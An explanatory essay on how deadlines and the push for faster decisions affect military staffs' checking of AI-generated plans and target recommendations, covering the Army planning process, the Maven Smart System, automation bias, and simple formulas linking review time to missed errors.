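# How time pressure and the push for faster decisions affect the checking of AI advice in military staffs

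## How a military staff plans against a deadline

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise a commander. Many staffs now use decision-support systems, software that analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. Some of these systems run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write prose on request. They can draft in minutes what would take a staff most of a day. Someone still has to check the draft, often under time pressure, meaning with less time than they would need to check it with normal care.

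In a scene from Small Wars Journal, the commander of a division (a formation of some 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers) is forward with a small command post, trying to reach brigade commanders and staff by radio. The commander needs a plan now, but the next meeting to work on possible plans is in three hours and the written order is due in 14. Suppose that the main headquarters has a language model that writes a full order in five minutes, and that the commander wants to send it in fifteen. The chief of staff, who answers for the quality of the staff's work, then has ten minutes to check it. The order reads well, but it sends a tank battalion over a bridge, and nothing in the text shows whether the bridge can carry tanks.

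### Seven steps, and who checks what

The US Army plans by a fixed routine, the military decision-making process, which takes a staff from receiving a mission to an approved order. The Army's field manual for commanders and staffs, *FM 6-0* (2016), sets out seven steps and the officers responsible for each. *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the manual's planning chapter, but Army instructors and exercise observers still use the same steps.

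When a mission arrives (step one), the commander and staff first work out how much time they have. They also assess themselves, including how experienced and rested the staff is. The chief of staff then draws up a timetable.

The Army considers step two, mission analysis, the most important. Officers study the order from the higher headquarters, list the tasks it states or implies, and ask for clarification where it contradicts itself. The intelligence officer leads a study of the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians and identifies gaps in what the staff knows. Every section updates its running estimate, a standing record of the facts and assumptions in its field. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes an inexperienced staff that copies "conduct river crossing" into its task list and moves on. A better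 staff asks where the river is narrow enough, and the banks firm enough, for a bridge.

In step three the staff develops courses of action, which are alternative plans for carrying out the mission that the commander can compare. Pitts lists the tests each must pass: the unit can carry it out, the likely gain justifies the losses, it would accomplish the mission, no essential part is missing, and it differs in substance from the alternatives. Planners also compare the strength of the two sides at each point where they expect a fight. Army guidance calls for 18 attackers per defender to break into a defended town, so anyone who does the arithmetic can see that a plan with three per defender falls short.

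Step four is the war game, in which the staff plays out each course of action, move and countermove. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. The operations officer plays the friendly side, the logistics officer works out whether supplies and transport can keep up, and the chief of fires judges whether artillery and other weapons can support each move. The staff lawyer reviews each plan under the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some headquarters also have a red team of officers who examine the plan as an enemy or an ally would.

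In Pitts's experience, the war game usually happens in the middle of the night, and participants soon answer "no change" at every turn, which the planner gratefully writes down. Tired officers were approving plans with little scrutiny before anyone offered them machine-written ones, and any fair judgement of AI-assisted planning has to start from that baseline.

The staff then compares the courses of action against criteria it began setting in step two, often using a scoring table. In the U.S. Army's sample table, one plan scores 11 weighted points and the other 10, with the lower total preferred. The Army tells staffs not to base the decision on such totals, because the weights are matters of judgement. The staff should tell the commander if any officers seriously disagree with the recommendation. In step six the commander chooses a plan and states how much risk to accept. If the commander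 changes a plan, the staff plays through the new version.

The staff writes the full order only in step seven. It checks the order for consistency twice, once against the order's own attachments and once against the plans of higher and adjacent headquarters. These checks find contradictions between documents, but they are a poor way to find a weak bridge. The staff would have found that in step two, when it studied the roads, or in step four, when it had to plan how the tanks would move. An order drafted entirely by a language model can reach the chief of staff without having gone through either step.

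### One third for the headquarters

Under the Army's rule for dividing time, a headquarters uses no more than one third of the time available before an operation starts and leaves at least two thirds for its subordinate units to plan and rehearse. If a division has 24 hours, it can use up to 8, leaving 16 for the units below it. With 6 hours, it can use up to 2, leaving 4. Each level below divides the time it receives in the same way. According to Pitts, the newer manual suggests that a headquarters spend 30 per cent of its own share on mission analysis and 20 per cent on developing courses of action. The table applies both rules.

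| | 24 hours available | 6 hours available |
|---|---|---|
| Division headquarters, total | 8 h | 2 h |
| – mission analysis | 2 h 24 min | 36 min |
| – developing courses of action | 1 h 36 min | 24 min |
| – all other steps | 4 h | 1 h |
| Brigade headquarters | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Battalion headquarters | 3 h 33 min | 53 min |
| Company commander | 2 h 22 min | 36 min |

In the six-hour case, the war game, the comparison, the commander's decision and the writing of the order must all fit into one hour. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, expects a properly manned division planning cell to need about two days for the whole process. According to the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025), junior leaders get four to eight hours for planning exercises in school but can expect only one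 or two in the field.

The two thirds of the time left to subordinates also gives them a chance to check the order. At a rehearsal that Pitts watched in Germany, a battalion planned to send four companies along one route to a night attack. A company commander asked which would go first, a question the battalion's senior officers had missed. When a headquarters uses more than its third of the time, as Pitts says the new staffs he observed consistently did, it leaves less time for the people best placed to notice such gaps.

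The Army lets the commander decide what a hurried staff may leave out, and offers several ways to save time. Officers can reuse existing estimates and go quickly to developing a course of action. The commander can sit with the planners and choose without waiting for a full briefing. Developing only one course of action saves the most time, because the staff can skip the comparison in step five. The commander then plays the course of action through mentally and hands it to the staff to refine. The Army reserves this method for severe shortages of time and acknowledges that the choice will rest largely on experience and intuition. Other techniques reduce checking little or not at all. For example, a headquarters can warn its units by voice so that they start planning early, or post liaison officers with the headquarters above. None of the listed techniques omits the final reading of the order.

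In exercises, staffs cut more than that. Harrell reports that divisions typically go straight from developing a course of action to choosing targets. They skip the war game, the step in which officers try hardest to find flaws in the plan, because their daily meeting schedule has no slot for it. The Army's manual instead suggests that staffs use time saved elsewhere for a more detailed war game.

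### From a proposed target to a strike

Targeting runs alongside planning. US joint doctrine describes it as a cycle: the commander sets objectives, the staff develops and ranks targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, a unit carries out the strike, and analysts assess the result. This cycle takes days for planned strikes. According to Harrell, divisions request outside support 72 to 96 hours ahead. A target that appears during the fighting goes through a shortened version, sometimes in minutes.

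Target development includes two checks that are easy to confuse. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, including whether a building is still what the file describes. Validation covers whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow the strike. A lawyer can apply the law correctly to a target listed as a barracks and still approve a strike on a building that is now something else. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that intelligence maps of the school in Minab had missed a former military site's conversion to civilian use. Vetting takes time because the analyst cannot rely on the target list alone and has to go back to the imagery and reports behind it.

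### Where the software comes in

In the United States, AI enters military staff work mainly through Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Defense Department. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the platform in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It brings satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one screen; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects one, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming the software's labels.

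A second layer of language models lets users ask questions in ordinary language, work through uploaded documents and request possible courses of action. Klare reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, ranked by importance, and produce new lists after each round of damage reports. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in this role. In 2026, after a dispute over its permitted uses, the Pentagon moved to exclude Claude and reached agreements with other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

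The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Marine Corps gained an AI tool for operational reports in June (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*) and opened Maven to all its commands in October.

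CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover only speed and staff numbers. It doesn't report how often labels were wrong or how many of those errors analysts caught. Replacing older systems with Maven also has a less obvious drawback. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Carrying information between those systems by hand was slow and no doubt produced errors, but it gave somebody a reason to look at each item and a chance to see that two sources disagreed.

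The use of AI in planning itself has gone less far, at least in public. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, which is step three of the process. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, fears that staffs will trust the system's numbers as American headquarters trusted the body count in Vietnam, a measure that only 2 per cent of the commanders in one later study thought effective. An instructor and two student officers at the Command and General Staff College have tested AI in the war game by having a language model decide the outcome of each turn. They described the trial in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026.

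### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means acting on automated advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. It is not improper in itself. For example, a logistics officer who accepts a correct fuel estimate from the software is relying on it, and saves an hour by doing so.

Overreliance is a narrower term that means accepting wrong advice that the person could have rejected with the available information. If the bridge's weight limit is in the engineers' files and the chief of staff approves the route anyway, that is overreliance. It is not overreliance if every file gives the wrong limit, because reading the draft more closely would not have helped. A short deadline makes this distinction less clear, since an officer may have access to a file but no time to open it.

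Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Writers on the Iran war, including Klare, often use the phrase for any growing dependence on AI. In the stricter sense, it is a habit of mind, which an officer can have for months without harm if the software happens to be right.

Relying too heavily on AI advice leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher. An error of omission is missing something the system did not flag, such as the real launcher under the trees or a clinic next door that isn't marked on the map. An officer with ten minutes to check forty proposed targets will spend that time on those targets, and even a careful check will miss the clinic because it isn't on the list.

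## Whether AI gives a staff more time or a faster pace

An officer with ten minutes to check forty proposed targets has fifteen seconds for each. Software that prepares targets faster could leave more of the day for checking, or it could put eighty targets on the list instead of forty. Which happens depends largely on why the headquarters wants speed. Armed forces were seeking faster decisions long before language models arrived.

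### Boyd's cycle and "decision advantage"

The modern argument for speed draws heavily on the ideas of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who first gave a briefing called "Patterns of Conflict" in 1976. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle, now usually called the OODA loop. Each side observes what is happening, orients by fitting what it sees to what it already knows, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so both sides must start again. If a division moves its river crossing while the enemy's staff is still planning to shell the old site, nobody will be there when the guns fire. After a few such failures, the enemy's commanders begin to doubt their own reports. Boyd's ideas shaped Marine Corps doctrine and the Army's plans for war in Europe in the 1980s.

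Tempo is the rate at which a headquarters makes and carries out decisions, relative to its opponent. A staff can therefore gain tempo by confusing the enemy as well as by hurrying. Popular versions of John Boyd's work tend to leave out confusing the enemy. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, notes that people often reduce the work to a claim that the shorter decision loop always wins, although Boyd hated oversimplification. In a slide quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, Boyd gave the aim as enmeshing the adversary in uncertainty, doubt and confusion. A staff that acts fast on a wrong picture of the situation can put itself in the same state.

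Today's official term is "decision advantage", roughly the ability to make sound decisions before an opponent can. The Defense Department's 2023 AI strategy, as the Department of the Air Force summarises it, sought decisions that were both "rapid" and "well-informed". Recent statements put more emphasis on speed. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that "speed wins". That passage is mostly about how fast the department adopts AI, but Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven lead projects, one of which covers AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The strategy also calls for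 measures of usage and "mission impact", but not for a count of the wrong recommendations that officers catch.

The Department of War announced the strategy with the sentence "Speed defines victory in the AI era." In April the air and space forces published their own strategies, which promised "decisive decision advantage" over rivals of similar strength, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying during the war with Iran that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also promised that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

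Allies use the same vocabulary. Australia has awarded $40 million to 14 "decision advantage" AI projects, according to *90 Second War*, an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The essay argues that an Australian force still doing its staff work by hand would slow down an American-led coalition. China has its own term, "intelligentization", which a defence white paper links to the modernisation of its forces, according to *Algorithms of War* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023). Three American officers on a brigade staff, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, warn that the time their unit gained from AI will be worth little if Russian or Chinese staffs learn to use it sooner. They add that controlling the tools well will matter more than adopting them first.

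### Two uses for a saved hour

In the Georgetown University study *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe software that could plan ammunition deliveries in minutes. They write that a staff could use the time saved to respond faster, or to review plans for longer and explore alternatives. In their larger example, the air tasking cycle, much of the time saved goes into a faster, more flexible air campaign. The cycle is a 72-hour routine for planning one day's military flights, and they estimate that software could speed up steps that now take 60 of those hours. Matching aircraft and weapons to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, though review and revision might bring the total to a few hours. Planners could then add targets after the current cutoff, 36 hours before the aircraft fly.

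The brigade staff at Fort Polk, Louisiana, is the best example of AI giving a staff more time. It produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, within the Army's one-third rule. Once, the lead planner talked through a defence for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later the staff had a draft order made from the transcript. The officers say the main benefit was "cognitive time" for the commander and staff to think about the fight. The staff developed courses of action themselves, and the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan for them to answer. Section chiefs found errors in the AI drafts before they went out. This is the officers' own account, with no comparison brigade or count of missed errors, but it shows how a staff can spend less time writing and more time on the plan.

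AI may also improve a check without lengthening it, by processing information that analysts would not get to. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Some of that information might have contradicted the case for a proposed target.

Another staff used the time it saved to plan faster. *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, an officer's account in From the Green Notebook, describes a command post exercise in which the staff saved hours of formatting by planning directly in Maven instead of making slides. The staff then had its sections work in parallel and cut the planning timeline in half. A shared digital map probably contributed as much to this as AI did.

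Even if its deadline stays the same, a staff can fill the time AI saves with more output. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, draws on work as a planner at US Forces Japan. Denzel warns that when another draft takes almost no effort, staffs are tempted to keep adding tasks and lines of effort until the plan feels complete, and a tidy plan can look ready before anyone has decided what matters most. Denzel's own team, however, made good use of extra drafts by generating several descriptions of the command's role and looking for where each one failed. The planners concluded that no single description would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. Denzel thinks faster planning should lead commanders and staffs to slow down, because finding those weak points takes time.

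Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could instead add to the pressure on staffs, because leaders who watch software assemble information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still requires. Officers may also check less because they assume the system has already compared its sources.

AI may save less time than it appears to, because people have to check its output. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examine proposals to use AI in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Software might recognise a launch sooner, giving leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system could raise a rare false alarm, with consequences so grave that someone would have to verify every warning. This could take up all the time gained. The problem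 is milder when a language model writes an order, but someone still has to look up details such as a bridge's weight limit, which planners would have checked while writing the order themselves.

### What waiting costs

The military case for speed is partly about saving lives, because a missile launcher that survives for another hour can fire during that hour. At least seven American troops had died by the second week of the war with Iran, some in a drone attack in Kuwait. According to figures in DefenseScoop, Iranian drone attacks had by then fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. These figures fit the argument that early strikes protect people. But a large air force was bombing the launchers throughout, so they can't show how much of the decline was due to AI, or whether any of it was due to speed.

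Faster planning at a higher headquarters can also help subordinate units check its orders, since an order issued two hours early gives brigades and battalions two more hours to find its gaps.

Stewart and Hinds, who advise the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on military and legal matters, argue for slowing some decisions. Armed forces already practise "tactical patience", holding back to see more, understand more and develop more options. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The head of Central Command later said that his forces had lacked the time to develop a "pattern of life", a record of who comes and goes around a possible target. Software can't produce such a record faster, because analysts have to wait while people go about their day. Older video would not have helped much either, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed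 how people moved around the city.

Supporters of AI can reply that faster paperwork would leave more time for watching, but Stewart and Hinds doubt it. They think extra time is valuable throughout the process, because officers come to understand a situation by working through the plan, and a staff that receives a finished recommendation misses much of that understanding. This objection applies less to the Fort Polk brigade, whose officers worked out the plan themselves and left mostly the writing to the software.

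Some judgements gain little from faster analysis. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a lawful strike may still lose the support of a local community or split a coalition. Summers would keep AI-assisted targeting but thinks governments should agree in advance which judgements must stay with people. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision-support systems may reduce harm to civilians, provided they support human decisions rather than replace them.

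To decide how quickly to act, a commander can compare what the enemy could do in the next hour with what the staff could learn in that time. The threat usually matters more when a launcher is about to fire. The staff has more reason to wait if the target is a house where a suspected commander sleeps every night, because another day of watching may show who else lives there.

### Review minutes per item

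A simple formula shows how deadlines, people and output affect the time available for checking:

m = 60nH/N

Here n is the number of reviewers, H the hours each can spend on review, N the number of items to check, and m the average minutes per item. The 60 converts hours to minutes. The formula assumes that one person checks each item. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Reviewers | Hours | Items | Minutes per item |
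|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Software produces ten times as many items | 6 | 10 | 600 | 6 |
| Commander halves the review time | 6 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Headquarters reassigns half the reviewers | 3 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| All three changes | 3 | 5 | 600 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the deadlines are the same but each item gets a tenth of the time. Suppose a careful check takes 20 minutes. Six people working ten hours can then check 180 items carefully. That is more than enough for 60 items, but with 600 they can either check 180 carefully and leave 420 unchecked, or spend only six minutes on each.

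Staffs could realistically lose reviewers too, because AI is promoted partly as a way to make staffs smaller. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

The formula can also show when AI leaves a staff better off. Suppose six officers have 16 hours and spend the first six drafting 60 items by hand, which leaves ten hours for review, or 60 minutes per item. If software drafts the items almost at once, the officers can review for all 16 hours, and each item gets 96 minutes. Each item still gets more than 60 minutes as long as the list stays below 96 items. If the list grows to 600 items, each gets 9.6 minutes, less than a sixth of the original review time, even though the staff spends every saved hour on checking.

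The average time per item doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. They could spend two minutes on each of 540 routine items and still have 42 minutes for each of the other 60, if they can tell which 60 matter. A staff also doesn't have to check everything a program produces. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that in one Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No crew would read them all. If the crew looks only at the top solution for each problem, it has about 20 solutions to check. But then the software's ranking determines what the crew sees, and the crew may never look at a better solution ranked lower.

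The formula also helps interpret figures in the news. The Cove's essay says that human review early in the Iran war was limited to under 48 seconds per target. That figure comes from dividing 12 hours by about 900 strikes, which assumes a single reviewer. Thirty reviewers splitting the targets would have had 24 minutes for each, and analysts may have checked many of the targets before the war began.

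### Pressure from the enemy, the commander and the software

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish "inherent" shortages of time, such as a missile's flight time, from "induced" ones, which arise when superiors expect people to keep up with a machine. It also helps a staff to treat the superiors' expectations and the machine's speed as separate sources of pressure, because a remedy for one may not affect the other.

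When the enemy sets the deadline, the staff can't negotiate more time. If missiles are on their way, officers need to have already decided which checks they will always make, and to have practised making them quickly. They may also have to accept a higher risk of error, because doing nothing could be worse.

A staff can discuss a deadline with its commander, explaining which checks it would have to skip and asking what the enemy would gain if the order went out two hours later. Performance measures create the same kind of pressure, since officers who know that superiors are tracking cycle time have a reason to approve things quickly. An ally's pace also creates this pressure, and it too is a matter of choice.

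A later deadline may not relieve pressure that comes from the software. If a program produces g items an hour for as long as the reviewers work, then N = gH and the formula becomes m = 60n/g, which doesn't depend on the hours worked. Six reviewers who receive 60 new items an hour have six minutes for each, however long they work. To give them more time per item, the headquarters has to add reviewers or send them fewer items an hour.

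These pressures often occur together, and a commander may blame the enemy for a deadline that has more to do with habit. The division commander wanted a machine-written order sent within 15 minutes, although a written order was not due for 14 hours. Before starting the ten-minute check, the chief of staff could have asked what the enemy was likely to do in the next hour. If the order would not have changed any of that, an engineer had time to look up the bridge.

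## How short deadlines change the checking of advice

A ten-minute check of an order usually differs from the first ten minutes of an hour-long check, because people who know that time is short work differently from the start. They speed up, look at less evidence and, if that doesn't save enough time, switch to a simpler way of deciding. Most of the research on this comes from students choosing between imaginary flats or gambles, which is very different from work in a division headquarters, but it helps to explain what a hurried officer does with an AI recommendation.

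### What a hurried reviewer leaves out

The US Office of Naval Research funded one of the more detailed studies, *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986). In it, 16 students chose among gambles whose odds and payoffs were hidden behind boxes on a computer screen. A box stayed open only while the student pointed at it, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long. Students opened boxes 35 times on average before choosing when they had no time limit, and fewer than 17 times when they had 15 seconds. Under the time limit, they also spent about a quarter less time on each box and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. There were signs that they changed their method too, more often comparing all the gambles on a single feature instead of weighing up one gamble at a time.

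Another ten students, who had 25 seconds, sped up and opened fewer boxes but kept their usual method. Payne and colleagues suggested from this difference that people adapt in a set order, and change their method only when working faster and looking at less are not enough. Their hypothesis is drawn from two small groups, but parts of it fit the results in *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, where people most often used four clues when they had plenty of time, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure.

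The order probably varies from person to person. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) describes laboratory evidence that people who speed up tend not to narrow their search, and vice versa. Some people overrun the deadline. Maule and Summers also asked 220 experienced managers about a recent rushed decision and found six ways of coping.

Nobody in these experiments was checking a recommendation. When there is one on the screen, the simplest method is to accept it unless something looks wrong. This requires different evidence from checking whether the recommendation is right. The chief of staff can judge whether the route looks wrong from the order alone, which is well written, but needs the engineers' file on the bridge to find out whether the route is right.

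In one common model of decision-making, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then answers. A time limit may lower that threshold and cut short the person's check of the answer, according to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a review of research on timed tests. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust. Under a deadline, people may stop adjusting too early.

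*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* used eye tracking and found that hurried people searched less and that their attention followed the wording of the choice more closely. If a file calls a vehicle a missile launcher, a hurried analyst may look at the long tube on its back rather than the farmyard around it.

Airport screening is a closer parallel to checking a target, because the screener has to decide when to stop looking. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that novices under time pressure searched faster, stopped searching sooner when a bag held no weapon, and needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. As a result, they missed more weapons.

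A simpler method can still be the better one when time is short. In computer simulations by Payne and colleagues, several simple rules beat the thorough method under a tight time limit because the thorough method did not finish in time. The students they tested also improved with practice, and in the second half of the session chose about as well with 15 seconds as with no limit.

A rule that uses less information isn't always faster. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017) compared two such rules. One chooses by the most important clue that separates the options, and the other counts the clues in favour of each. The first was slower and did worse under time pressure, until the researchers changed the layout to make the deciding clue easier to find. Similarly, an instruction to "check only the bridges" will save a staff time if the order lists its bridges, but perhaps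 not if someone has to find them in forty pages.

Competing work can weaken a check even when the deadline is long. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links complacency to having other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. An officer with twenty minutes to check a target while also answering the radio may do no better than one with five uninterrupted minutes.

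### When relying more on the system is right

An officer may be more accurate than the software with an hour to work but less accurate with six minutes. Suppose both must judge whether a vehicle in an image is a missile launcher. The system is right 85 per cent of the time whatever the deadline, while the officer is right 90 per cent of the time with an hour and 70 per cent with six minutes. If their mistakes are independent, an officer with an hour will be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements and should usually overrule the system. When the officer has only six minutes, the system will be right in about 71 per cent of disagreements, so the officer should usually accept its answer.

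In this example, relying more on the system raises accuracy. Out of 100 vehicles, the hurried officer would judge 70 correctly alone and 85 by always following the system. But the system is wrong about the other 15, and even in a hurry the officer would have judged ten or eleven of those correctly. The extra reliance is therefore justified overall but includes about ten cases of overreliance. Going back to unaided judgement would remove those errors but bring back about 25 that the system had prevented. A way to tell which recommendations are doubtful would help.

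Researchers have to measure overreliance only on cases where the advice is wrong, because a rise in reliance across all cases could come entirely from people accepting correct advice.

Experiments on time pressure have found both justified reliance and overreliance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave people between two and ten seconds to compare two faces. Unaided accuracy was about 68 per cent with ten seconds and 63 per cent with two, while the simulated system was right 92.3 per cent of the time at every time limit. When rushed, people changed their answers more often and gained more from the advice. They did not clearly accept more of the system's errors, though each person saw only two errors at each speed. In the luggage experiment, the aid was right 85 per cent of the time and people working alone were right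 88 per cent of the time, and time pressure did not make people depend on the aid more. But in the second of two experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure increased overreliance when people saw the advice before answering.

The case for relying more on the system assumes that it stays accurate under the same deadline. Software can compute an answer in a fraction of a second, but the information it uses can be out of date. If a headquarters moves too fast for analysts to update their maps, the system's advice becomes less accurate, as does the officer's judgment. When the officer and the system work from the same blurred image, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes matter most, since bombing a farm truck and missing a launcher have very different consequences.

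An officer also needs to know how often the system is wrong about the kind of item on the screen. Hua and colleagues told their participants the exact figure, which an officer may not have.

### Errors that pass and checks that pay

The error detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches. A staff that can estimate it can also estimate how many errors will get through:

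errors that pass = N × p × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of items, p is the system's error rate and d is the error detection rate. Suppose the six reviewers from the earlier table have ten hours each and the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. (All the numbers are again invented.) With 60 items, the reviewers have an hour for each and catch 80 per cent of the errors, so on average they miss 0.6 of the three errors in the list. With 600 items, they have six minutes for each and catch only 30 per cent, so they miss 21 of the 30 errors.

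That is 35 times as many errors, although the system is no less accurate than before. The longer list alone would raise the number tenfold, to six, if the reviewers still caught 80 per cent of errors. Weaker checking multiplies that by 3.5. To let only 0.6 errors through on the longer list, the reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of errors in six minutes per item. If their checking did not improve, the system's error rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 700.

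The longer list also contains 570 correct recommendations instead of 57, which may be what the commander cares about. The formula leaves out errors of omission, such as the unmarked clinic next door.

When software becomes more accurate, the number of errors that reviewers miss may fall by less than the number it makes. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that advises doctors on prescriptions, highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors instead of 80 because they trust it more. On the 60-item list, they would still miss an average of 0.6 errors, the same number as before.

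A second formula shows when a check is worth making:

p × d × L > C

A check is worth making if it is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose a check takes six minutes and catches 30 per cent of errors, and the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If a missed error would lose the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000, or 15 minutes, which is more than the six minutes spent checking. If a missed error would lose 200 minutes, the expected saving falls to three minutes, and the check is no longer worth making. The break-even point is a loss of 400 minutes.

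An error in a routine supply request might cause only a few hours of extra work, too little to justify a check. Nobody can sensibly measure a family's deaths in a mistaken strike in staff time, but any very large loss makes even a check that catches few errors worthwhile.

The exception is rubber-stamping, which means formally approving advice without a check that could find an error. Rubber-stamping catches no errors, so its expected gain is zero, however large the loss from a mistake would be. Reminding officers how serious a mistake would be does not help if they have no access to the imagery used to select the target.

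A check can do more harm than using up the reviewer's time. If the enemy is firing, each minute of delay might do as much harm as losing three minutes of staff work. The six-minute check would then do as much harm as losing 18 minutes, more than the 15 it saves on average when a missed error wastes 1,000. *When time is money* describes experiments in which delay reduced the expected payoff. People who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort.

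Reviewers can also reject good advice. With the system's help, participants in the face-matching study were right 78 to 80 per cent of the time, well below the system's own 92.3 per cent. They missed most of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. A staff should count the rejection of good advice among the drawbacks of checking.

The reviewers can use their 3,600 minutes to check every item briefly or to check fewer items for longer. If they spend six minutes on each of the 600 items, they catch nine of the 30 errors. Suppose a 20-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors in the items checked. The reviewers have time for 180 of these longer checks, and if they pick the items at random they will catch about seven errors, slightly fewer than with brief checks of everything. But if they can pick 180 items on which the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will catch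 about 14.

### What the studies measure

Researchers measure how people use advice in several ways, and a result can look quite different depending on the measure. For example, four reviewers might each receive 100 recommendations, five of them wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the system | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
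| Rejects the five wrong items | 95% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Rejects five correct items | 95% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 95 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 |

Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice, is the same for the second reviewer, who is perfect, and the third, who makes matters worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation changed how often people relied on the AI without a matching change in their accuracy.

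Some studies measure how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the average weight that participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This shows that participants relied more on the advice, but the average does not separate good advice from bad.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a broader measure of reliance and tests it on people building web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. The measure's developers reasoned that a valid score should be higher with the shorter deadline, because earlier studies had found that time pressure increases reliance. This is a fair way to test a new measure, but it means that a higher score in the one-hour group can't count as independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

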